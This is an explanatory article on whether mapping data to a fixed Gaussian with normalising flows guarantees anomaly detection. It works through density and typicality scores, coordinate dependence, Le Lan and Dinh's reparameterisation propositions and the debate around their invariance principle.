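# Does mapping data to a fixed distribution guarantee anomaly detection?

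## Fixed target distributions and the scores built on them

Anomaly detection finds observations that depart from what is normal, such as a fraudulent card payment, a worn bearing in a machine, or an unusual tissue sample. It also safeguards other learned systems, whose outputs become less trustworthy on inputs unlike their training data. Bishop (1994), in *Novelty Detection and Neural Network Validation*, studied this loss of reliability in a neural network that monitored oil flow in pipelines. Many current detectors learn a map that sends normal data to a distribution chosen in advance, usually a standard Gaussian, the bell curve with mean zero and variance one in every coordinate. The detector flags a new input if the map sends it to a place where samples from the chosen distribution would rarely fall.

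Detectors of this kind learn without labelled anomalies, because anomalies are rare and labelling them takes expert time. Ruff, Kauffmann and colleagues (2020) also point out in *A Unifying Review of Deep and Shallow Anomaly Detection* that the collected examples usually don't cover everything that could go wrong. The standard approach is therefore to model the normal data and treat departures from the model as anomalies, assuming the training set contains few anomalies.

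An inlier is an input that counts as normal, and an outlier (or anomaly) is one that the detector should flag. Experiments often test instead whether an input comes from the same source as the training data (in-distribution) or a different one (out-of-distribution). This is easier to set up, because a researcher can train on one public dataset and test on another. *Why Does Counterintuitive Likelihood Behavior Rarely Emerge in Tabular Anomaly Detection?* (Kim, Phee and Yoon, 2026) treats anomaly detection and out-of-distribution detection as the same task, as do many other papers, but the two can differ. For a model of cat photographs, a dog is out-of-distribution. A LaPerm, a rare cat breed that Ruff and colleagues use as an example, is in-distribution, but whether a detector should flag it depends on what the detector is for.

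### Which 95%?

Without labels, a detector has to divide possible inputs into a normal region and an abnormal one using only the training distribution. It is natural to require that the normal region hold most of the probability, say 95%. Le Lan and Dinh (2021), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, observe that infinitely many regions meet this requirement. For a one-dimensional standard Gaussian, the interval from −1.96 to 1.96 holds 95% of the probability, and so does everything above −1.645. Everything outside the interval from −0.063 to 0.063 also holds 95%, and choosing that as the normal region would make the most central values anomalous.

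The usual way to choose among these regions is by density. The density at a point is the probability per unit of volume there, so multiplying it by the volume of a small region around the point gives roughly the probability of landing in that region. Unlike a probability, a density can exceed one. For example, a variable spread evenly over an interval of length 0.1 has density 10 throughout the interval.

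Suppose the normal region consists of all points whose density exceeds a threshold, set so that the region holds 95% of the probability. Ruff and colleagues note that this is also the smallest region by volume that holds that much. Any other region holding 95% must replace some high-density areas with low-density ones, which take up more volume for the same probability. For a one-dimensional standard Gaussian, the smallest region is the interval from −1.96 to 1.96. However, volume and density both depend on the coordinates used to describe the inputs, so the smallest region can change when the coordinates do.

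### Sending data to a Gaussian

Density is hard to estimate when inputs have many coordinates, and a colour image of only 32 by 32 pixels already has 3,072. A normalising flow gets around the difficulty with an invertible learned map f, which turns an input x into a latent vector z = f(x) with the same number of coordinates. The designer fixes a target distribution for z before training. The change-of-variables formula then gives the density of x exactly:

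log p(x) = log p(z) + log |det J(x)|

Here p(z) is the target's density at z, and J(x) is the matrix of partial derivatives of z with respect to x. The absolute value of its determinant is the factor by which f stretches or squeezes volume near x, so the last term is called the volume term. To see why the formula needs this term, let x follow a Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation 2. The map f(x) = x/2 sends it to a standard Gaussian, whose density at zero is 0.399. The map halves the length of every interval, so the same probability is spread over twice the length in x, and the density of x at zero is 0.399 × 0.5, or about 0.2.

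Practical flows stack many simple invertible layers and add up their volume terms, as does the flow inside *VAN-AD* (2026), a detector for time series. One common design, the coupling layer, leaves half of the coordinates unchanged and shifts and rescales the other half by amounts that a neural network computes from the unchanged half. Because the output still contains the unchanged half, one can recompute those amounts and undo the step. The layer's determinant is the product of the scale factors, so a layer that only shifts has a determinant of 1 everywhere. Kim and colleagues separate flows with a fixed volume term from flows whose volume term varies with the input, a difference that matters for anomaly scores.

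Training maximises the average log-density of the training inputs or, equivalently, minimises its negative, as in *Inspectorch* (2026), which uses flows to search solar observations for rare events. With a standard Gaussian target, the quantity to minimise for each input is, up to a constant,

½‖f(x)‖² − log |det J(x)|

where ‖f(x)‖ is the length of the latent vector. The first term alone would shrink all the data to the origin. The second stops this, because shrinking lowers the determinant and raises the loss. For the simplest possible flow, f(x) = a(x − b) on the line with a positive, the balance falls where b is the mean of the data and a is one over their standard deviation. Training has then rediscovered the textbook recipe for standardising a variable. A deep flow does the same job for shapes that no shift and rescaling could turn into a Gaussian. Given unlimited data and a flexible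 enough map, the loss has its minimum exactly where the model's density equals the true one, and at that point the latent vectors of normal data follow the target perfectly. No outlier enters the calculation at any stage.

A variational autoencoder (VAE) also has a fixed target, but no invertible map. An encoder network turns each input into a small distribution over latent vectors, and a decoder network turns a latent vector back into an input. Training balances accurate reconstruction against a penalty that keeps the encoder's distributions close to the target. The latent space usually has far fewer dimensions than the input, so the change-of-variables formula does not apply and an input's density can only be approximated.

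### The density score

Bishop's 1994 rule flags an input when its estimated density falls below a threshold. In practice, one computes −log p(x) as an anomaly score, so that high scores mean low density, and sets the threshold from the scores of normal data. A threshold at the 95th percentile of those scores accepts 95% of normal inputs. Under this score, the most normal input is the mode, the point where the density peaks.

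That consequence is harmless on the line and strange in high dimensions. The density of a standard Gaussian in D dimensions is proportional to exp(−‖z‖²/2), so it is highest at the centre. Yet draws almost never land near the centre. The derivation in Wegner (2021), in *Lecture Notes on High-Dimensional Data*, needs little more than addition. Each squared coordinate averages 1, so the squared length ‖z‖² averages D, and the length itself ought to be near √D. Its variance also stays below 2 in every dimension, which means that the spread around √D does not grow as D does. Wegner's simulations, with 100 random points per dimension, gave these average lengths:

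| Dimension D | √D | Average length | Variance of length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10.00 | 10.10 | 0.54 |
| 10,000 | 100.00 | 100.03 | 0.52 |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000.00 | 1,000.03 | 0.44 |

Nearly all of the probability therefore lies in a thin shell of radius √D, a result called the Gaussian annulus theorem. As the distance r from the centre increases, the density falls like exp(−r²/2), but the surface area of the sphere at that radius grows like r to the power D − 1. The product of the two peaks at r = √(D − 1). For a latent vector with 3,072 coordinates, the shell has a radius of about 55.4, and the chance that a random draw has length below 50 is less than one in a trillion.

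Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*, give the example of a Gaussian over images, centred on a uniform grey picture. The grey picture has the highest density, so a density score would rate it the most normal image possible, even though no sample from the Gaussian resembles it.

In a critical review of Le Lan and Dinh's paper, appliedAI TransferLab points out that a region around the centre holds more probability than any part of the shell with the same volume. The shell holds more in total only because it is so much larger. Calling the centre anomalous requires comparing points by their length, which groups together all points at the same radius. That may be a sensible way to compare latent vectors, but using a Gaussian does not require it.

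### The typicality score

Nalisnick and colleagues proposed a rule that does treat the centre as suspect. It rests on the typical set, an idea from information theory. Let H be the entropy of the distribution, which is the average value of −log p(x) over its own draws. A sequence of N independent draws belongs to the typical set when

| H + (1/N) Σ log p(xₙ) | ≤ ε

for a small tolerance ε. In words, the average log-density of the sequence is close to the value one should expect. When N is large enough, a sequence drawn from the distribution falls in this set with probability above 1 − ε.

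The typicality score applies the same comparison to new inputs and flags those whose log-density is far above or below the average. Nalisnick and colleagues estimate H by averaging −log p(x) over the training set and set the tolerance by repeatedly resampling held-out normal data. They surveyed earlier detectors and found none that flagged inputs for having too high a density.

For one draw from a standard Gaussian the condition simplifies. The constants cancel and leave

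½ | ‖z‖² − D | ≤ ε

which describes a shell around radius √D. The theorem about typical sets concerns long sequences, and it may seem odd that the condition works for a single vector. It works because the log-density of a Gaussian vector is itself a sum over D independent coordinates, which do the job of the N draws.

When a vector drawn from the target distribution has 3,072 coordinates, its squared length has mean 3,072 and standard deviation about 78. A density score that accepts 95% of draws flags only latent vectors longer than roughly 56.6. A typicality score with the same acceptance rate flags those with lengths outside the range from about 54.0 to 56.8. The scores differ most at the zero vector, whose log-density exceeds the average by 1,536, with a standard deviation of only 39. The density score therefore rates it as the most normal point, while the typicality score rates it as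 extremely atypical.

### What exactly gets a score

Both rules require a density, which can be either the target's density at the latent vector or the flow's full density at the input, including the volume term. A detector can also score the latent vector directly, without using a density. The literature sometimes uses "likelihood" or "typicality" for more than one of these scores.

| Score | Quantity | What it flags |
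|---|---|---|
| Latent density | log p(z) | latent vectors far from the centre |
| Latent norm | gap between ‖z‖ and √D | latent vectors that are too short or too long |
| Data density | log p(z) plus the volume term | a low total, or a total far from its average |
| Whole-vector test | all D coordinates of z | coordinates that do not resemble independent Gaussian draws |

The comparisons in *Mitigating the Likelihood Paradox in Flow-based OOD Detection* (2026) include three scores for the same kind of flow: the data density, the typicality score computed from that density, and the gap between ‖z‖ and √D. The last two are both called typicality, but only the density-based one depends on the volume term. According to Nalisnick and colleagues, Choi and co-workers had already tested whether latent vectors fall outside the Gaussian shell.

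For a standard Gaussian target, log p(z) depends only on the length of z. The latent density and the latent norm therefore use the same information, but differ in whether a very short vector counts as normal. The data density can differ between two inputs whose latent vectors have equal length, because f may stretch space more around one than around the other. In a flow with a fixed volume term, the log data density is the log latent density plus a constant, so the two densities rank all inputs identically.

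A whole-vector test looks for patterns that a vector's length doesn't show. For example, a latent vector whose 3,072 coordinates all equal 1 has length √3,072, so it sits in the middle of the shell and passes the latent-norm test. But its coordinates clearly don't look like independent draws from a standard normal distribution.

### Error rates and the hope placed in a known target

A detector's false-alarm rate is the share of inliers it flags, and its detection rate is the share of outliers it flags. Lowering the threshold on an anomaly score can raise both rates and cannot lower either. Ruff and colleagues advise choosing the balance to suit the application, because a missed case is harmful in medical diagnosis, while a system that monitors a heavy stream of data must keep false alarms low.

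Suppose five inliers have anomaly scores 1, 2, 3, 4 and 8, and two outliers have scores 3.5 and 9. A detector that flags everything above 5 flags one outlier and one inlier, so its detection rate is 50% and its false-alarm rate is 20%. Lowering the threshold to 3.2 catches both outliers but also flags two inliers, which raises the false-alarm rate to 40%.

The AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) summarizes the ranking over all thresholds. It is the probability that a randomly chosen outlier has a higher anomaly score than a randomly chosen inlier. The example has ten such pairs. The outlier with score 9 scores higher than all five inliers and the one with score 3.5 scores higher than three, so the AUROC is 8/10, or 0.8. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. A value well below 0.5 means the score usually ranks inliers as more anomalous than outliers.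 Kim and colleagues cite a well-known failure in which a flow called Glow was trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of animals and vehicles, and tested against SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers. The density score had an AUROC of 0.064, so the house number had the higher density in about 94% of pairs.

An AUROC measures how well a score detects the particular outliers the experimenter chose, so a high value on images of house numbers does not guarantee a high value on X-rays.

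The review *Machine Learning* (2025) gives the usual expectation, that out-of-distribution data will have lower density under a model of the training data, and warns that even perfect density estimation cannot guarantee good detection. A fixed target seems to support a stronger argument because its density is known exactly. Nobody knows the true density of natural images, but the standard Gaussian has a formula, so anyone can calculate its 95% shell before collecting any images. Le Lan and Dinh, who call such a target the canonical distribution, considered the possibility that knowing it exactly also means knowing its normal and abnormal regions, so that a detector would only have to check where an input lands.

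For detection to work, inliers must land in the abnormal region no more often than the chosen false-alarm rate allows, and outliers must land there more often than inliers do. A perfect match to the target describes where the training distribution as a whole lands. The hope is that it also determines where individual outliers land.

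## How a change of coordinates changes which points look anomalous

If a flow gives images of house numbers a higher density than the photographs it was trained on, it may have estimated the density badly. Le Lan and Dinh ruled out this explanation by assuming a perfect model, whose density equals the true density of the data at every point. They then examined how a change of coordinates affects the density and typicality scores.

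An ordinary change of scale can change which points are flagged as anomalous, even when the distribution is known exactly and nobody makes a mistake. Suppose a laboratory measures the concentration of a substance in blood, and the natural logarithm of the normal readings follows a standard Gaussian. One technician analyses the logarithms and another analyses the readings themselves. Each accepts the smallest region that holds 95% of the probability. On the log scale this region runs from −1.96 to 1.96, which corresponds to readings between 0.14 and 7.1. On the original scale it runs from 0.026 to 5.2. The technician who uses logarithms therefore flags a reading of 0.05 and accepts a reading of 6, while the other does the opposite.

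The change-of-variables formula explains the disagreement. Rearranged to give the density in the new coordinates, it reads

density at f(x) = p(x) / |det J(x)|

The logarithm stretches the scale near zero and compresses it at large values, so it lowers the density of small readings relative to large ones. A change of units, say from milligrams to micrograms, would leave the ranking of points by density unchanged, as a flow's fixed volume term does.

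The puzzle about the centre of a high-dimensional Gaussian also depends on coordinates. Le Lan and Dinh rewrite the Gaussian in hyperspherical coordinates, which describe a point by its distance r from the centre and D − 1 angles. The density in these coordinates accounts for how surface area grows with r, so along a fixed direction it is zero at the centre and highest at the shell.

### Flattening any distribution

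Some maps remove every difference in density. In one dimension, the cumulative distribution function F does this, where F(x) is the probability of drawing a value no larger than x. For a standard Gaussian, F sends 0 to 0.5, 1.96 to 0.975 and 3 to 0.99865. If the density p is positive throughout an interval, F rises steadily from 0 to 1 across it and has an inverse. Let Z = F(X). Then for any u between 0 and 1,

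P(Z ≤ u) = P(X ≤ F⁻¹(u)) = F(F⁻¹(u)) = u

so Z has a uniform distribution between 0 and 1. The change-of-variables formula agrees: the derivative of F is p, so the new density is p(x)/p(x) = 1. The map gives each piece of the line a length equal to its probability. For the Gaussian, the interval from 0 to 0.1 shrinks to a length of 0.04, and the interval from 3 to 3.1 shrinks to 0.0004.

The Knothe–Rosenblatt map extends this to D dimensions. It replaces the first coordinate with its cumulative probability, and each later coordinate with its cumulative probability given all the earlier ones. Abu Zaid (2022) explains why the result is uniform in the appliedAI TransferLab review *The hidden assumptions and pitfalls of density based anomaly detection*. Each new coordinate depends only on the old ones up to its own position, so the matrix of partial derivatives is triangular and its determinant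 is the product of its diagonal entries. These entries are the conditional densities p(x₁), p(x₂ | x₁) and so on, which multiply to the joint density p(x). Changing coordinates divides the density by this determinant, so the new density is p(x)/p(x) = 1 everywhere in the unit cube. Le Lan and Dinh require a density that is strictly positive on a convex set, which is a set that contains the straight line between any two of its points. Abu Zaid also requires the conditional probabilities to be differentiable.

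In the new coordinates, each score has the same value at every point. A density threshold therefore either accepts every point in the cube or flags every point. The uniform distribution on the unit cube has entropy 0 and log-density 0 at every point, so the typicality condition becomes |0 + 0| ≤ ε, which every input and every group of inputs satisfies.

Combining two such maps also gives a map between any two distributions that meet the conditions. The first maps the data to a uniform distribution, and the inverse of the second maps the uniform distribution to the target. A continuous, invertible map from the data to a standard Gaussian therefore exists regardless of which inputs are anomalies.

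Such a map can send an anomalous input to the point of highest latent density. Suppose the normal data form two equally large clusters, each a Gaussian with standard deviation 1, centred at −3 and 3. The density at 0, in the gap between them, is about 45 times lower than at the centre of either cluster. But 0 is the median of the data, so the map sends it to the median of the standard Gaussian, where the density is highest. A detector that scores only the latent density would therefore rate 0 as the most normal input. Adding the volume term recovers the low density at 0, because that term converts the latent density back to the density in the original coordinates.

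### Giving each point any density

Flattening gives all points the same density. In their Proposition 1, Le Lan and Dinh show that a map can instead give each point whatever density one chooses. Let s(x) be the desired density, a continuous function that always stays above some fixed positive number. The map leaves the first D − 1 coordinates unchanged and replaces the last one with

z_D = ∫ p(x₁, …, x_{D−1}, t) / s(x₁, …, x_{D−1}, t) dt, with t running from 0 to x_D

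Because p and s are both positive, z_D increases with x_D, so one can undo the map. The lower bound on s keeps the integral finite. The matrix of partial derivatives is again triangular. Its diagonal entries are all 1 except the last, which is p(x)/s(x), because differentiating an integral with respect to its upper limit gives back the integrand. The determinant is therefore p(x)/s(x), and the density at the new point is

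p(x) ÷ [p(x)/s(x)] = s(x)

A density has to integrate to 1, but s can still be almost anything because the map changes the size of the space. Suppose the data is spread evenly between 0 and 1, and s is 0.1 between 0.4 and 0.6 and 1 elsewhere. (This s has jumps, but a smooth version behaves almost identically.) The map stretches the middle section from length 0.2 to length 2 and keeps the total length of the rest at 0.8, so the total probability is still 0.1 × 2 + 1 × 0.8 = 1.

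Le Lan and Dinh use a two-level function like this to make a detector completely wrong. Suppose someone knows the true inliers and outliers, and picks a ball of inliers that holds 5% of the probability. They set s to 0.1 inside the ball and 1 outside it. In the resulting coordinates, a density score that accepts 95% of draws flags exactly the points in the ball, so it flags only inliers and accepts every outlier.

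The typicality score fails in the same way. The average log-density in the new coordinates is 0.05 × log 0.1, about −0.12. The log-density differs from this average by 0.12 outside the ball and by 2.19 inside it, so the ball again looks atypical. The argument works for any ball of inliers that holds less than half of the probability.

The same detector would succeed in coordinates that give the true outliers low density, but constructing those coordinates requires already knowing which inputs are outliers. The problem remains even with a small set of meaningful features. If one coordinate records an object's size and another its brightness, stretching part of either axis can still change which objects have low density. Le Lan and Dinh also warn that an attacker could use such a change of coordinates to manipulate a detector's results without altering the trained model.

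### White pixels in a black image

The same paper has an example that uses ordinary pixel values. Le Lan and Dinh sampled 5⁶ = 15,625 pixels, each with a red, green and blue value, and arranged them in a square image. Most pixels are shades of black, with all three values between 0 and 10. A few are white, with values between 255 and 256, and even fewer are dark grey, with values between 10 and 11. The values are uniformly distributed within each range.

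A pixel is dark grey with probability β = 0.0001. Otherwise it is white with probability α and black with probability 1 − α. The black values fill a cube of volume 1,000, while the white and dark grey values each fill a cube of volume 1. Dividing probability by volume gives a density of α(1 − β) for white, (1 − α)(1 − β)/1,000 for black and β for dark grey.

Le Lan and Dinh report that white and black have the same density, about 0.001. The journal prints α = 1001⁻³, but this must be a misprint. The densities are equal when 1,000α = 1 − α, which gives α = 1/1001. The printed value is about one in a billion. It would give white pixels by far the lowest density, and an image of this size would almost certainly contain none. With α = 1/1001, the results match the authors' description:

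| Pixel | Volume | Probability | Density | Expected number in the image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 1,000 | 0.9989 | 0.0010 | 15,608 |
| White | 1 | 0.0010 | 0.0010 | 16 |
| Dark grey | 1 | 0.0001 | 0.0001 | 2 |

A person looking at the image would pick out the white pixels and might miss the dark grey ones. A density score instead flags the dark grey pixels first, and no threshold separates white from black. The typicality score gives the same result, because white and black pixels both have almost exactly the average log-density.

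White pixels are a thousand times rarer than black ones, but they also occupy a thousandth of the volume, so the two densities match. White stands out to a viewer because it is far from all the other colours, and density does not measure that distance. A different brightness scale could make white look anomalous by density. If the scale spread the white values over three times the range in each colour, their volume would grow 27-fold and their density would fall to about 0.00004, below that of dark grey.

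Le Lan and Dinh worry that inputs have usually passed through processing that nobody designed with anomalies in mind. For example, manufacturers tuned film and image sensors to a reference portrait called the Shirley card, and the makers of CIFAR-10 and SVHN shrank their images to an arbitrary size. Le Lan and Dinh acknowledge that people rarely distort inputs to mislead a detector.

Comparing the probabilities of whole regions avoids densities, and these probabilities stay the same under any invertible map. But someone has to choose the regions, which again raises the question of which 95% to call normal. Discrete data such as words have probabilities rather than densities, so there is no volume for a change of coordinates to distort, but these probabilities also depend on a designer's choice, namely how to divide text into units.

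### The invariance principle

These constructions show that the results of density-based anomaly detection depend on the coordinates. Le Lan and Dinh consider this a defect. They hold that, with unlimited data and a sufficiently flexible model, a detector should flag the same points under any continuous invertible change of coordinates.

Their argument starts from classification. A photograph is one possible record of an object, and it depends on the lighting, the camera and the file format. The label "cat" describes the animal, so it shouldn't change with the record. Researchers have trained classifiers on bitmaps, JPEG data and even encrypted images, using the same labels each time. If c is a perfect classifier for inputs x, and f is an invertible change of coordinates, then undoing f and applying c gives a perfect classifier for f(x). For instance, classifying points by whether their squared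 coordinates add up to more than 1 gives the same labels as classifying them by whether r² exceeds 1 in hyperspherical coordinates.

Le Lan and Dinh accept that some representations are easier to learn from when data are limited, but they expect this advantage to disappear with unlimited data and model capacity. They treat anomaly status, like a class label, as a fact about the object behind the input. In their view, current practice already assumes this, because researchers apply density scores to raw pixels or to features learned for other tasks and rarely justify the choice.

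The analogy with classification is weakest when it comes to learning. A classifier learns from labelled examples, which keep their labels when a map moves them. A detector trained only on normal data has no labels and must rely on the data's distribution, which a change of coordinates can turn into almost any other distribution.

### Scientists who can record only ranks

According to Abu Zaid, reviewers at ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, welcomed the paper's challenge to current practice but rejected the paper mainly because they disagreed with the principle. Abu Zaid gives the year as 2020, but *Crawl and Visualize ICLR 2021 OpenReview Data*, by the GitHub user evanzd, lists the paper among the 2021 submissions, with ratings of 3, 4, 4 and 4. The average rating that year was 5.4. Le Lan and Dinh presented the work at a NeurIPS workshop in 2020 and kept the principle in the 2021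 journal version.

Abu Zaid sides with the reviewers and illustrates the objection with a story about scientists who study a new particle. They know that its state is a number between 0 and 1, and that the density of states is uniform except in one of n equal intervals, where it is half as high. They want to find this anomalous interval, but their instrument can only report which of two particles has the higher state. So they compare each particle with many others and record the fraction that had a lower state.

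This fraction is the particle's cumulative probability, so the scientists have unknowingly applied the flattening map. Their records follow a uniform distribution wherever the anomalous interval lies, so Bayes' rule leaves their initial beliefs about its location unchanged, even after infinitely many measurements. If they had measured the state directly, a histogram would have revealed the interval.

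In this example, a detector that satisfies the principle must give the same result from the states as from the ranks. The ranks contain no information about where the anomalous interval is, so the detector must also ignore that information in the states. Abu Zaid calculates that, averaged over the n possible locations, at most 2/n of the region such a detector flags can lie in the anomalous interval. With 100 intervals, that limit is 2%, compared with an average of 1% for picking one interval at random.

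Abu Zaid then generalises the result to any detector that obeys the principle and learns only from the distribution of normal data. With unlimited data, such a detector is equivalent to applying the Knothe–Rosenblatt map and flagging whatever lands in a fixed part of the unit cube, which its designer must choose before seeing any data. In one dimension, the detector flags fixed percentiles, such as the lowest and highest 2.5%. It could flag the gap between the clusters at −3 and 3 only if it also flagged the median of every other distribution.

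The objection is strong, but it applies only when the detector has nothing except normal data. Le Lan and Dinh recommend adding explicit prior knowledge, for example by dividing the data density by the density of an assumed background distribution. This ratio stays the same in all coordinates. They don't propose a detector that satisfies the principle with normal data alone. Abu Zaid prefers to drop the principle as a general requirement and choose the representation carefully. All three accept that the distribution of normal data in coordinates chosen without justification doesn't determine which inputs are anomalies.

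Shell No5's *Anomaly Detection and Invertible Reparameterizations* (2020), a blog post about the workshop paper, traces the disagreement to the definition of an anomaly. If an anomaly is defined as an input with low density in its original coordinates, a perfect density model finds every anomaly. If being anomalous is instead a hidden property of the object, the task resembles two-class classification, and the principle becomes more reasonable, though still demanding. But then a perfect density model isn't guaranteed to find every anomaly, even in the original coordinates.

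The post also suggests a weaker requirement, invariance only under changes known not to matter. For example, rotating or shifting a whole system of particles doesn't change its physics, so a model should give the system the same density before and after. This approach requires knowledge of the particular problem, and the post leaves open whether it would beat a large general-purpose model.

### Choosing a unit of volume

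A probability density is probability per unit volume, and the measure of volume depends on the coordinates. In *The Geometry of Neural Nets' Parameter Spaces Under Reparametrization*, Kristiadi, Dangel and Hennig (2023) discuss a related inconsistency in neural network parameters, where changing coordinates can move the peak of a probability density. They show that the inconsistency disappears if one states the metric (the rule for measuring distances) and transforms it together with the coordinates.

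The same approach would reconcile the two laboratory technicians. If they agreed in advance whether equal lengths stand for equal differences in concentration or for equal ratios, they could use either scale and reach the same verdicts. But they could not work out from the readings alone which choice makes the unhealthy samples stand out, because that requires knowledge about the disease.

The volume term in a flow expresses the density in the input's coordinates, so two perfect flows give an input the same density even if they map it to different latent vectors. That density still depends on the choice of input coordinates, as the white pixels illustrate. A score that uses only the latent vector also depends on which map the flow learned in training.

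Proposition 1 alone does not rule out a guarantee for such a score. Its map changes the distribution of the data as well as the density of each point, so the mapped data will generally not follow a standard Gaussian. Requiring the latent vectors to follow the target exactly would exclude most such maps. However, Le Lan and Dinh's second proposition shows that an inlier and an outlier can exchange densities even when the distribution stays the same.

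## Swapping an inlier and an outlier without changing the distribution

Le Lan and Dinh's second proposition concerns maps whose output follows the target distribution exactly. It applies to any density p that is strictly positive on a convex set in two or more dimensions, and to any inlier and outlier in the interior of that set. Le Lan and Dinh prove that there is a continuous, invertible map f from the set onto itself that exchanges the densities of these two points without changing the distribution. If X follows p, so does f(X). Their construction exchanges the densities by swapping the two points.

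The standard Gaussian meets these conditions, so a developer could confirm that the latent vectors of normal data follow the target exactly, even though a particular outlier sits at the centre and a particular inlier sits far out in the tail. A map like f is distribution-preserving, meaning that it moves individual points but leaves the overall distribution unchanged, much as stirring evenly mixed coffee and milk moves the drops without changing how the mixture looks.

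### The construction

Under a uniform distribution, a region's probability is proportional to its volume, so any map of the distribution's support onto itself that preserves volumes also preserves the distribution. The proof therefore begins by making the distribution uniform with the Knothe–Rosenblatt map K, which sends the inlier and the outlier to two points a and b inside the unit cube. Neither point lies on the cube's surface, so the balls of some small radius ε around a and b both fit inside the cube.

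The next step is to find a larger ball that is centred halfway between a and b and contains both. Its radius is R = r₀ + ε, where r₀ is half the distance between a and b. This ball may stick out of the cube. In the unit square, for example, a circle through (0.3, 0.02) and (0.7, 0.02), centred on their midpoint, drops well below the bottom edge. Le Lan and Dinh solve this with a linear map L, which stretches the cube by a factor of R/ε in every direction perpendicular to the line through a and b and leaves distances along the line unchanged. L multiplies all volumes by the same factor, so the distribution remains uniform on the stretched cube.

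We can check that the ball now fits by undoing the stretch. This turns the ball into a thin ellipsoid that extends R from its centre along the line but only ε in the perpendicular directions. The ellipsoid lies within the capsule made up of the two small balls and everything between them, and the capsule lies inside the cube because the cube is convex.

Le Lan and Dinh then twist the ball. Each point turns around the centre, in a plane that contains a and b, by an angle that depends on its distance r from the centre:

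angle = π (R − r) / ε if r is less than R, and 0 otherwise

At r = r₀ the angle is π, a half turn, so the two points swap places. At r = R the angle has fallen to zero, so the twisted ball joins continuously with its surroundings, which don't move.

The twist preserves volume because each thin shell of the ball turns as a rigid body. In two dimensions, it sends the polar coordinates (r, φ) to (r, φ + angle(r)). The matrix of partial derivatives is triangular with ones on the diagonal, so its determinant is 1. A small patch has area r dr dφ, and the twist doesn't change r, so the patch keeps its area. The same reasoning works in D dimensions because the twist changes only the last of the D − 1 angles, and the volume of a small patch doesn't depend on that angle.

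Undoing the stretch and then the Knothe–Rosenblatt map completes the construction. Writing T for the twist, the whole map is

f = K⁻¹ ∘ L⁻¹ ∘ T ∘ L ∘ K

read from right to left. K makes the data uniform, the three middle maps together keep it uniform, and K⁻¹ turns the uniform distribution back into p.

### A swap inside a two-dimensional Gaussian

In a two-dimensional standard Gaussian, an inlier at (0, 0) has density 1/(2π), or 0.159, and an outlier at (3, 0) has density 0.159 × exp(−4.5), or 0.0018. The coordinates are independent, so the Knothe–Rosenblatt map replaces each one with its cumulative probability. This sends the inlier to the middle of the unit square and the outlier to a point 0.00135 from the right-hand edge, which leaves room for ε = 0.001.

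Half the distance between the points is r₀ = 0.2493, so R = 0.2503 and the stretch is R/ε, or about 250-fold. The points move as follows, with the stretched coordinates measured from the midpoint:

| After this step | Inlier | Outlier |
|---|---|---|
| Start | (0, 0) | (3, 0) |
| Make uniform | (0.5, 0.5) | (0.99865, 0.5) |
| Stretch | (−0.2493, 0) | (0.2493, 0) |
| Twist | (0.2493, 0) | (−0.2493, 0) |
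| Undo the stretch | (0.99865, 0.5) | (0.5, 0.5) |
| Undo the uniform map | (3, 0) | (0, 0) |

Only points inside the ellipse move. The ellipse has area π × 0.2503 × 0.001, or about 0.0008, and area equals probability in the unit square, so the map moves about 0.08% of the probability mass. In the original plane, the affected region is a thin strip along the horizontal axis that runs from just left of the origin to about 3.39 and is at most 0.005 high. About eight of every 10,000 draws from the Gaussian would fall inside it.

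In this example, an unstretched disc of radius 0.2503 would also have fitted inside the square, but twisting it would have moved almost 20% of the distribution. The proof uses the stretch so that it works for any pair of points, but the stretch also keeps the disturbance small.

The swap also reverses the typicality results. Since f(X) has the same distribution as X, its entropy is still about 2.84 and its average log-density is still −2.84. The log-density differs from this average by 1.0 at the origin and by 3.5 at (3, 0), so after the swap the inlier has the gap of 3.5 and the outlier has the gap of 1.0. If the density and typicality scores each accept 95% of draws, both accept vectors of length up to 2.45 in two dimensions. Both scores therefore accept the inlier and flag the outlier before the swap, and do the reverse after it.

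### Rotations and the one-dimensional case

The best-known maps that preserve a standard Gaussian are rotations about its centre. They can't swap an inlier and an outlier, because the density at a point depends only on its distance from the centre, which a rotation doesn't change. For example, a rotation can take (3, 0) to (0, 3) but not to the origin. No other linear map can make the swap either. Multiplying a standard Gaussian vector by a matrix A gives it covariance AAᵀ, which equals the identity only if A is a rotation, a reflection or a combination of the two, and all of these preserve distance from the centre.

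The twist gets around this because it is nonlinear and centred elsewhere. Statisticians studied nonlinear maps that preserve the Gaussian well before flows were introduced. *Certain Characterizations of Normal Distribution via Transformations* (Hamedani and Volkmer, 2001) describes these maps as less well known than the rotations and constructs a more general family than earlier work had.

In one dimension there is no room to go around a point. A continuous, invertible map of the line must always increase or always decrease. If it increases, the values below x are exactly the ones it sends below f(x), so

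F(f(x)) = P(f(X) ≤ f(x)) = P(X ≤ x) = F(x)

where F is the cumulative distribution function of the target. The first equality holds because f(X) follows the target. Since F has an inverse, f(x) = x, and the map does nothing. If the map decreases, the same steps give F(f(x)) = 1 − F(x). For a standard Gaussian this means f(x) = −x, which keeps every density the same.

If the map is continuous and invertible, a one-dimensional Gaussian target therefore determines the latent density of every input. But this density can still be misleading, as it was for the gap between the two clusters at −3 and 3.

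### Every map that hits the target

The twist is one of very many maps that preserve the target distribution. Suppose f and g are two invertible maps that both send the data distribution exactly to the target. Define h = g ∘ f⁻¹, which maps a latent vector back to its input and then applies g. If Z follows the target, f⁻¹(Z) follows the data distribution, so g(f⁻¹(Z)) follows the target again. Hence h preserves the target distribution, and g = h ∘ f. Conversely, applying any map that preserves the target distribution after f gives another map that sends the data distribution to the target.

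One perfect map, such as the one built from Knothe–Rosenblatt maps, is therefore enough to construct all the others. *Indeterminacy in Generative Models* (2022) likewise shows that, for models that generate data from a fixed latent distribution, the remaining freedom consists of the maps that preserve that distribution. *The Incomplete Rosetta Stone Problem* (2019) also uses such maps to describe infinitely many solutions to the related problem of recovering independent signals.

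For any flow f that maps the data distribution exactly to the target distribution, and any inlier x_in and outlier x_out, we can choose a map h that preserves the target distribution and swaps the latent vectors f(x_in) and f(x_out). Then h ∘ f also maps the data distribution exactly to the target, but it sends x_in to f(x_out) and x_out to f(x_in).

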